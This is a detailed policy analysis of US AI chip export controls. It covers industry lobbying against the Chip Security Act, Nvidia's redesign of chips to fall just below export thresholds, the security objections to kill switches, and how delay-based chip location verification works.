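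Nvidia had considerable influence within the association. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, a longtime SIA board member, helped direct the SIA's lobbying, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (1 December 2026). CBS put the cost at nearly $10.5 million and described the aim as preserving the industry's ability to sell technology to China. That aim is broader than defeating location checks, so the figure is not what the industry spent against the Chip Security Act. The sum is also tiny for Nvidia, which takes in that much revenue about every twelve minutes.

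AMD has lobbied as well. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two companies were pressing the Trump administration to remove or soften the China chip provisions in the new defence bill, including the AI Overwatch Act. Although they compete for customers, neither wants Congress to close a market to both.

All of this is lawful, and some of it is useful. Congress employs few chip engineers, and the companies know things about firmware and supply chains that legislators would struggle to learn elsewhere. But the companies also have the most money at stake, and this conflict of interest matters most when they say that something can't be done.

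### The dispute over feasibility

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's private view differs from the SIA's public one. He said that when technical safeguards came up in discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". MIT Technology Review published his account on 12 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

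The account rests on Foster's word. He told the magazine that the representatives "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Foster also wants the bill to pass, but he is harder to mislead about chips than most legislators because he was a particle physicist and designed several of them. He said in 2025 that the technology to track chips was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

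Other evidence also suggests that location verification is feasible. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an advocacy group, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". It adds that working prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100 chips. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows its processors already contain the secret key a location check would need.

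Transformer reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, estimates the firmware update might cost less than $1 million to roll out. IAPS also estimates that the check would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is far below the $200 million assumed earlier for a full system with staff. If IAPS is even roughly right, the industry's China lobbying cost about as much as running the servers for a year.

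Still, Foster and the SIA could both be right, because "feasible" can mean several things. A check that works in a demonstration may not work on millions of chips in dozens of countries, against smugglers trying to fake the answers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group that opposes the bill, argues that smugglers can easily fake some kinds of location check, and that checks based on signal delay are complex and often can't pinpoint a chip. It also gives the example of a server in Singapore, for which even a perfect location check would give the same result whether the server belonged to Google's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company.

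A smuggling check doesn't need a street address, which weakens the second of these points. To show that a chip hasn't moved from Malaysia to China, the check only needs to rule out a move of that distance. The Singapore example shows a serious limit on what location checks can achieve. It supports also checking who uses the chips, but it isn't evidence about whether location checks would work.

The trade associations are right that a ping can't reach a chip in an "air-gapped" data centre, which has no connection to outside networks. For these sites, the bill accepts on-site audits and company statements instead. The evidence that Nvidia can build a location check is much stronger than the evidence about how well the check would perform at full scale. In March 2026 it was fair to call that performance "untested", but the evidence that Nvidia can build the check makes "potentially infeasible"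 hard to justify.

### Studies, deadlines and a choice of methods

A company that can't stop a rule can ask for more time to study it. The July 2025 letter called for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress legislated. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the trade associations also wanted the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" first. The Fund calls this a Catch-22, because companies would oppose deploying the technology and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to wait.

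The criticism has merit, but a government can avoid the circularity by testing a check on, say, 10,000 exported chips for six months and then extending it to the rest. A request for a study is reasonable if it specifies the question, who will answer it and by when, but a request without a deadline has the same effect in practice as opposing the rule.

Deadlines raise the same problem. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days, and critics replied that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. This objection would be decisive if the bill required new hardware, but IAPS estimated that a firmware update could be rolled out in as little as six months. Even that would leave no margin under the original deadline. Later drafts set a longer deadline, which gave the industry some of what it had asked for, although no public record shows that the SIA's letters caused the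 change.

A longer list of permitted methods can weaken a rule even when each addition has a good reason. Air-gapped sites need the audits and company statements that the 2026 texts accept, but the list itself doesn't limit those methods to such sites. A company that can choose freely will usually choose the cheapest method, so each addition can only lower its costs, and may lower the chance of detecting diversion. Commerce could prevent this by accepting audits only where a ping can't work, and a chip maker that wanted a weak rule would lobby against that condition.

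### Why delay has lasting value

Chips sold without a security feature stay in use for years. Large cloud companies generally depreciate their servers over five or six years. Some investors think AI chips lose most of their commercial value in two or three years, but an outdated chip can still train and run models, which makes it especially useful to a buyer who can't legally get a newer one. In late 2025, cloud companies were still renting out Nvidia's A100, which launched in 2020.

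The chips already sold and in use are called the installed base. A rule that applies only to new exports changes the installed base slowly, at a speed that depends on how fast sales are growing. If every chip lasts five years, the share of exported chips in use that have the feature would be:

| Time since the rule took effect | If exports stay level | If exports double every year |
|---|---|---|
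| One year | 20% | 52% |
| Two years | 40% | 77% |
| Three years | 60% | 90% |
| Five years | 100% | 100% |

Each year of delay moves the whole table back by a year. At Nvidia's current rate of data-centre sales, and assuming again that half are exports, a one-year delay would let about $215 billion of chips leave the country without the feature. Rapid sales growth reduces the effect, because new chips soon outnumber old ones and are more powerful. A delay therefore does the most lasting harm to enforcement if it covers the peak of a boom and sales then slow.

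A software update could in principle add a check to older chips. However, the June 2026 text covers most of them only when they next move, and nobody running smuggled chips will willingly install a tracker. The Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. Whatever Congress does, those chips will work until about 2029 if they last five years.

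Features that need new hardware take much longer. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that research has to start early because changes to AI hardware take so long to reach commercial production. If Commerce ordered a hardware feature at the end of 2028, and chips took three years to design and stayed in service for five, the last chips without the feature would leave service around the end of 2036.

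By delaying a rule, chip makers can also outlast the political support for it. In 2025, as the Trump administration was relaxing some controls, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this might not last much longer. A chip maker could reasonably have hoped then that waiting would make the bill irrelevant. Congress has since become stricter, so waiting may have hurt the industry more than it helped.

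The long life of chips is also the best reason not to rush security requirements, because chips with a badly designed check would stay in use as long as chips without one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that older chips could keep a vulnerability after the government has updated its requirements, leaving security teams to manage it in products near the end of their lives. Makers can fix most software faults with an update, but many operators install updates late or never.

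### Backdoors and the Clipper chip

Nvidia's main public objection concerns security. In August 2025, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, days after China's internet regulator summoned it over the H20 chip. The post argues that a remote off-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and that good security relies on several layers of protection, so that no single fault can bring down a whole system.

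A kill switch would create a fault that could disable many chips at once. Suppose every chip obeys a shutdown command signed with one secret key. Anyone who steals the key, bribes somebody who holds it or finds a flaw in how chips check the signature can shut down every chip they can send the command to. Ordinary failures tend to affect one machine or one building, but this one could hit thousands of data centres in an afternoon. Nvidia points out that its GPUs are also in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. Limiting the rule to exported data-centre chips would help less than one might expect, because makers sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries and may well ship the same firmware everywhere.

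A feature that only reports location carries risks too. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that attackers who found a flaw in it might learn where chips are located in sensitive government and military systems, or might use the feature to break into the chip.

Both Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. It encrypted phone calls but let the government listen in. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. With every call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Officials with both halves of the chip's key could use this data to recover the call's encryption key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the design. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip, and political support for it collapsed.

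Blaze's own paper, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), describes a flaw that let users escape surveillance. The flaw did not let strangers listen in, although the Center describes it as allowing unauthorised access through the back door. The receiving chip checked the access block with only a 16-bit checksum, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts. The call would then go through with full encryption, and the government would be unable to decrypt it.

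The history therefore supports the security objection less directly than people who cite it suggest. It shows that a government feature designed in secret can contain a serious mistake, and that customers may refuse to buy a product they don't trust. Blaze's attack is most like a smuggler faking a location reply, which would make a tracking rule less effective but wouldn't endanger an honest customer's data centre.

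Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that a location check doesn't have to be able to disable a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes a software ping check that places a chip within about 50 miles. The software can't change what the chip does or read what it computes, and a chip that failed the check would keep working. The check would use the authenticated connections operators already use to manage their chips, which limits how much new code it needs, though any new code can contain bugs.

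The Action Fund also uses Nvidia's own words against it, quoting the company as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". Nvidia's sentence begins with the word "optional", and a check that the law requires isn't optional. Even so, Nvidia objects in the post to permanent controls that users can't see or refuse. Published software that an owner can inspect, and can switch off if willing to explain why, is very different.

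The security argument deserves more weight against some proposals than others. O'Gara and colleagues treat location verification separately from offline licensing, in which a chip operates only with a valid licence. Foster said in 2025 that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Newsroom America reports that he plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate.

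| Proposal | Could it stop a chip from working? | Security objections that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and company statements | No | Leaked records of where chips are |
| Ping-based location checks | No | Leaked location data; bugs in the added software |
| The 2025 Senate bill's study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Not by itself, but a later rule could | The kill-switch objection, if Commerce acted on the study |
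| Foster's operating licences | Yes | All of the above, plus mass shutdown through a stolen key or a faulty licence system |
| Offline licensing | Yes | The same as for Foster's licences |

Nvidia's strongest argument therefore has little to do with the first two proposals, which are closest to becoming law. The company can fairly answer that the first steps may lead to the later ones. Foster supports both, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location data could be used to deactivate chips in countries under export controls. A law that prohibited remote shutdown would meet this concern better than the current wording, which states only that Congress hasn't required it. If Nvidia still opposed location checks after such a prohibition passed, that would suggest security was not its main concern.

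### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia's public position changed in late 2026. In May 2025, Jensen Huang had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Fortune reported. By the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, he accepted that smuggling was happening.

Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it had "confidence in Congress" to set limits on which chips companies may export to countries of concern, and how many. It also supported legislation to give the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access to chips a firmer legal basis. The company said that its tracking software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, that it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, and that it was creating a chief compliance officer post. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said that the government sets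 policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully".

This is much milder than calling a rule "sweeping overreach". But the commitments are uneven. Nvidia endorsed the idea of limits on exports to China without saying how strict they should be. On smuggling, it said it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration, which could mean supporting the Chip Security Act or trying to weaken it.

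The timing also gives reason for doubt. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that there was growing consensus in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia announced its measures eighteen days later, the same week Huang was due to face questions from Congress, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Once a law looks likely, a company gains more from helping to write it than from opposing it, so Nvidia's change of tone would make sense whether or not it had changed its mind.

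Senators from both parties were sceptical at the hearing. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify chip sales to China. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, questioned Huang's credibility and called for the committee to subpoena Nvidia board members (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

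Nvidia's later lobbying will be better evidence of its position than its testimony. If the Chip Security Act becomes law in roughly its June form, the Commerce Department will write the rule and still have most of the important choices to make. Nvidia could ask for mandatory reports and outside testing, or it could ask Commerce to accept its own software as sufficient, which would make a product it controls the legal standard and leave AMD to match it. Much of this lobbying will happen in meetings with officials. CBS News reported that Teter had spoken several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

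## Redesigning chips to fall just below a legal limit

Lawmakers who get a rule past the lobbying still have to define which chips it covers. If it covers only chips above a technical limit, a company can design a chip just below that limit and sell it without having to comply. Nvidia has done this several times, though to stay under US export limits rather than to avoid tracking. The limits and the chips' specifications are public, so anyone can compare them.

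### How export rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length.

The bit length is how many binary digits each number has. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. BIS uses the highest speed the maker claims in a manual or brochure.

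Interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). It matters most for training, because developers spread a large model over thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an ordinary digital AI chip needed a licence for China only if it had both an interconnect speed of at least 600 GB/s and a score of at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect test and added density. Its two tiers together cover a data-centre chip that meets any one of these conditions:

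- a TPP of at least 4,800;
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6;
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

For the weaker chips in this group, a maker could notify BIS and ship after 25 days if the agency didn't object. BIS added the density test so that buyers couldn't match a restricted chip by combining many small, powerful ones.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the 2022 limit. Its interconnect runs at exactly 600 GB/s, just enough to meet the rule's other condition. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could take the A100 outside the rule by lowering either number. It cut the interconnect to 400 GB/s and called the result the A800. The other key specifications stayed the same or nearly so, according to HotHardware's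 *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*.

Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter of 2022, around the time the rule came out, The Express Tribune reported. The government had warned the company in August 2022 that chips matching the A100 in both peak performance and interconnect would need a licence. Nvidia also said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit. That mattered because the rule covered any chip "programmable to have" the faster interconnect, so a software lock that a customer could remove would not have been enough.

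The H100, Nvidia's next flagship, has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit. Nvidia cut the chip's interconnect speed from 900 to 400 GB/s and sold the modified version in China as the H800. The H800 also lost most of its speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientists need for simulations but AI developers rarely use. It could still do AI calculations as fast as the H100.

A slower interconnect slows training more when the chips spend more of their time waiting for one another. Suppose a training run on unmodified chips spends 20% of its time moving data over these links, and the chips can't calculate while they wait. On A800s the data transfer takes 1.5 times as long, so the whole run takes 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.1 times as long. On H800s the whole run takes 1.25 times as long. An analyst quoted in ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* called the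 A800 a significant downgrade for data centres that use thousands of chips, but good engineers can avoid some of the delay. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, a rival to leading American models, on 2,048 H800s, using software it had written to make better use of the links.

### The H20 and the 2023 limits

BIS said in its 2023 rule that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 limits with "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. BIS didn't name the chips, but the A800 and H800 fit the description. Both have a TPP above 4,800, so the new rule covered them whatever their interconnect speed.

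Nvidia had samples of three new chips for China by 9 November 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced the rule, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Each chip falls just under a different limit, based on the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*, so Nvidia clearly designed all three around the rule. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the limit of 2,400. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of 3.13, 2.2% below the limit of 3.2. The L2's density of 5.2 is well above that limit, but its TPP of 1,544 is 3.5% below 1,600, the point at which density starts to count.

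The H20 is the most important of them. It uses the same large piece of silicon as the H100 but is limited to 15% of the H100's computing performance. Spreading so little performance over so much silicon is expensive, but it lowered the density to 2.9. Because the 2023 rule had no interconnect test, Nvidia could restore the H100's full interconnect bandwidth of 900 GB/s.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Performance density | Covered by the 2022 limits? | Covered by the 2023 limits? |
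|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia did the same with a gaming card. The RTX 4090 exceeded the 4,800 limit by about 10%, so Nvidia made the RTX 4090D for China with a TPP of 4,707, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*. The density tests don't apply to chips under 4,800 that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. A data-centre chip as powerful as the 4090D would have needed a density below 1.6, and the 4090D's is above 7.

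### Why the H20 stayed useful for running models

The 2023 rule also had no limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

To write each token (a word or part of a word), a chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that store what the model has learned, from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H20 reads in about 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in about 21. The calculation needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all, which the H20 finishes in half a millisecond. The H20 therefore spends nearly all its time reading, and it can write about 57 tokens a second, compared with 48 for the H100. This fits Patel and colleagues' finding that one of the new China chips ran language models over 20% faster than the H100.

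The H20's advantage disappears when one chip serves many people at once. The chip can then read the parameters once for everybody, but it has to calculate separately for each person. In this simplified example, calculation becomes the bottleneck on the H20 at about 37 simultaneous users and on the H100 at nearly 300. A large, busy service would still get far more out of H100s.

Training needs even more calculation, which makes the H20 a poor substitute for the H100. Matching the computing performance of 1,000 H100s would take almost 6,700 H20s. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the average price in 2024 was about $12,000 for an H20 and $28,000 for an H100 or its successor. On those figures, the H20 cost nearly three times as much as the H100 per unit of computing performance, but only a little over a third as much per unit of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's chip was therefore bad value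 for training, the use that most worried BIS, but good value for another use that was growing quickly.

### Raimondo's warning

On 2 December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a defence conference in California that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line and it still enabled China to do AI, she would "control it the very next day". *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (Martin, 2023) reported that she singled out Nvidia and asked Congress for more money for BIS, which then had a budget of $200 million.

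Raimondo also conceded that export controls had traditionally worked by drawing such lines, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control* (2023). She wanted government engineers to tell companies what China must not be able to do, and to keep talking with company engineers to settle the details. Nvidia replied that it was following the government's "clear guidelines" and working to offer compliant products.

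Commerce didn't carry out the threat. Nvidia began shipping the H20 in February 2024 and sold it until April 2025, three months after Raimondo left office. Before that, the A800 and H800 had been legal for about a year. Nvidia therefore had an AI chip it could sell to China without a licence for about 26 of the 30 months after October 2022. Nvidia took weeks to produce samples of a new design, while BIS took a year to revise its first rule and the government took about 14 months to act on the H20.

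### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect, the two strengths Nvidia had kept. The government did this without first publishing a new limit, which is close to what Raimondo had threatened. But the administration reversed the policy about three months later, as *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts.

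It went much further in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the United States got 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It has the same TPP of 15,832, which is more than three times the limit that ruled out the A800 in 2023 and nearly seven times the H20's TPP. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

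The new limits, from 2026, seem to have been set to fit existing products. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the limit. This is better for chip makers than redesigning their products to fit the limits, as Nvidia did in 2022 and 2023.

The H200 still needs an export licence, and the conditions include independent testing in the United States of its performance and security, according to a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). This is a real improvement on relying on the maker's own specifications. Few of the chips had reached China by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China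 under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing's import limits then kept most of each buyer's US-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

Kessler himself pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. A threat to close loopholes overnight works only if the next official wants to close them.

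### Did Nvidia comply or evade?

Nvidia's case is that the government published a limit and Nvidia sold chips below it. BIS had said that it wanted focused controls that left civilian trade alone, so it had chosen to permit sales of chips under the limit. A company can't spend years developing a chip to meet a limit that officials haven't announced, and if Nvidia had held back, AMD or Huawei could have taken the sales. BIS itself remarked in 2023 that "compliance programs are designed to follow the rules as they are written" when explaining why companies' own programmes couldn't replace regulation.

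Officials still had good reason to be annoyed. BIS wrote the 2022 rule to limit China's ability to develop advanced AI, but the H800 gave Chinese developers the full AI computing performance of the best chip on the market. BIS described its density test as a way to prevent "technical workarounds".

The A800 and H800 are clear examples of minimal compliance, since Nvidia broke no law but the rule failed to achieve much of its purpose. BIS shares the blame, because a rule that applies only when a chip meets two conditions lets the maker avoid it by giving up whichever one matters less. The H20 is a weaker example, because Nvidia gave up 85% of the H100's computing performance, and BIS had said that its main concern was the training of advanced models. The H20's strong performance at running models mostly shows that BIS had measured the wrong thing for that use.

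It would also help to know what Nvidia told the government beforehand, because a company that shows regulators a design and hears no objection has a much better defence than one that surprises them. Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the A800.

### Definitions that would let chips avoid a security duty

The June 2026 version of the Chip Security Act defines covered chips mainly by the export classification that the 2023 limits created. A chip with the H20's ratings falls outside that classification, so a maker might be able to sell it abroad without a location check. A buyer who wanted to avoid tracking would need 6,700 of these chips to replace 1,000 H100s for training, which would deter most buyers. But about 840 would be enough to replace them for running models for a few users at a time.

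The bill's extension to "functionally equivalent" products could close this gap, depending on how Commerce interprets that phrase. The H20 is equivalent to an H100 for some work but far from equivalent for other work, so Commerce would have to specify which work counts.

Another weakness of the bill is that it covers only products designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090D, sold for gaming, and its L20, sold for data centres, use the same chip design, but the 4090D has about two and a half times the TPP. A tracking duty with the same restriction would give a maker a reason to sell powerful cards as gaming products and leave buyers to put them in servers.

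When a rule covers only a narrow range of specifications, a chip maker could also escape it by improving the chip. According to JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips*, the 25% tariff on chips like the H200 applies to those with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, or to those in a similarly narrow range around the MI325X. A chip with the H200's computing performance and a bandwidth of 5,100 GB/s would avoid the tariff because it falls outside both ranges, yet it would still qualify for case-by-case review.

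Companies can exploit the numbers within a duty as well as the numbers that decide which chips it covers. Suppose a rule requires 95% of a customer's chips to pass a location check every 90 days. A customer with 100,000 chips could lose 5,000 without failing, and a chip that passed on the first day could spend the next 89 days in another country. A maker that wanted to do the minimum would design its system to meet exactly those figures. Some tolerance is unavoidable because chips break and networks fail, but Commerce should expect makers and customers to use all of it.

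A general standard gives a maker no number to design under. The bill uses such a standard when it requires a mechanism to show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted a chip. This would be harder than a numerical limit to meet on paper while defeating its purpose. But even a company that wanted to comply fully couldn't be sure in advance that it had, and a reluctant one could spend years arguing over what "significant" means.

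## Security features that depend on the maker's good faith

Even a rule that covers every relevant chip depends on the maker to build a check that works. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a feature is weak because the maker was reluctant or because of a real engineering problem. Location checks based on signal delay, the on-chip method closest to becoming law, are a good example.

### How a delay-based check works

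Satellite positioning of the kind phones use is a poor fit for data centres, because GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls and easy to fake, as Transformer points out. Delay-based verification relies instead on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It has five steps:

1. During production, the maker gives each chip a secret key and issues a certificate that links the matching public key to that chip.
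2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number it has never used before, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. A recording of an old reply would fail because the number is new.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the maker's certificate to check the signature.
5. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it. Somebody records the result and follows up any failure.

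Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go out and come back, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres is at most

*d* ≤ 100 × *t*.

Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is in Singapore. A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 km of the server. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, almost 2,000 km from Singapore, would need about 20 milliseconds to reply, so this chip passes the location check. If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away. Both Johor and Shenzhen are within that range, so the server couldn't tell whether the chip had been smuggled or the network was slow.

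Radio and laser links through air or space are faster than fibre, so the fibre figure isn't an absolute limit. A regulator who wanted a limit that holds for any network would use 150 km per millisecond. In the Johor example, that raises the limit from 400 to 600 km but doesn't change the conclusion.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary, explains that someone trying to hide a chip can add delay to its replies but can't remove it. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little. The check is useful only if someone investigates when replies are repeatedly slow or don't come at all.

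The time the chip takes to sign its reply also adds to the upper bound on its distance from the server. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, the bound grows by 1,000 km. The server can correct for this, but it can safely subtract only the shortest time in which a chip of that model could sign. The maker knows that minimum better than anyone else and can change it in firmware, so it could slow signing to make the check less precise without breaking it.

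In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) compared six ways to check where chips are and rated only delay-based verification as both highly effective and not invasive. Its main weakness is that a chip can't respond while it is in a box. Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports the chips legally and then re-exports them. Such chips may leave the country without ever having been switched on there.

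### Tests on real GPUs

The method has worked in a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips, with servers from Google's cloud service. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) has the most detailed public measurements. Alpay and Alpay rented GPUs and tried to locate them without help from Nvidia or the cloud provider. They used public measuring points with recorded positions, including RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small probes. For a machine with a B200, a Blackwell chip, the nearest probe recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of the probe. Combining the results from all the probes placed it within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named.

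| Machine | Measuring points that answered | Result | Wrong locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 169 | Within 44 km of the stated site | All 11 |
| V100, an older Nvidia chip | 167 | Within 270 km | All 11 |
| A rented machine in Sofia, Bulgaria | 30 | Continental scale only | Not Reykjavik |

The differences come mostly from how close the measuring points were. The reliable measuring point nearest the V100 could only place the machine within 298 km, and the tightest bound for the machine in Sofia was 3,168 km. A government that wanted to locate chips in Malaysia accurately would have to put servers in or near the country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), relaying another outlet's report, cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such checks are accurate to about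 20 miles (32 km) at best. The B200 result is close to that estimate.

These tests show that the timing works, but not how a complete system would do against a smuggler, because nobody running the machines was trying to cheat. The probes also timed replies from the host computer's network connection, not signed replies from the GPU, so they located the computer but couldn't confirm which chip was inside it. In the B200 test, the researchers had to discard one probe, which recorded an impossibly fast reply because its registered position was wrong. A regulator would therefore need to know exactly where its own servers are.

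### What only the maker controls

Anyone can time a reply, and a government could run the servers itself. But without the maker's certificates, a server can't verify that a reply came from a particular H100 rather than a nearby laptop.

Some researchers are trying to reduce this dependence. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns that attackers may be able to extract the secret keys from chips, and proposes recognising each chip by small physical differences instead. Alpay and Alpay built such a fingerprint by measuring how long different parts of a GPU take to read memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, and it distinguished two Blackwell cards with 100% accuracy. But the cards were different models, and a regulator would have to tell apart thousands of chips of the same model. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for evidence that this can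 be done. For now, the maker's keys remain the practical way to identify a chip.

Firmware gives the maker even more control. When a chip signs its reply, it can include a measurement of the firmware it is running, which a checking service compares with the value the maker has published for an approved version. A match shows that the customer hasn't altered the firmware, but not that the approved version is secure. If the maker approved firmware with a weak location check, every chip running it would still pass this comparison.

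Features that reuse existing parts of a chip can have a similar problem. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record the operations it performs, which could help a regulator limit how the chip is used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these counters the weakest of three designs against a determined cheat, because firmware can access them and Nvidia built them for debugging.

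Makers also decide how quickly to fix a fault, and whether an owner can undo the fix. Chips can block old firmware, which stops an owner from going back to a version with a known flaw. H100s appear to have this protection, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that it is probably not secure enough and that a reliable version might need new chips. If so, even a maker that fixed every fault within a week couldn't be sure the fixes would last on a smuggled H100.

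A regulator may also be unable to get the records. Nvidia's terms for its confidential computing products, which include its attestation service, allow it to collect a customer's IP address and the identity of each GPU for security and troubleshooting. The company says it deletes the data when it no longer needs them for those purposes. That is sensible for privacy, but an investigator trying to find out two years later where a chip last connected may find that the records have been deleted.

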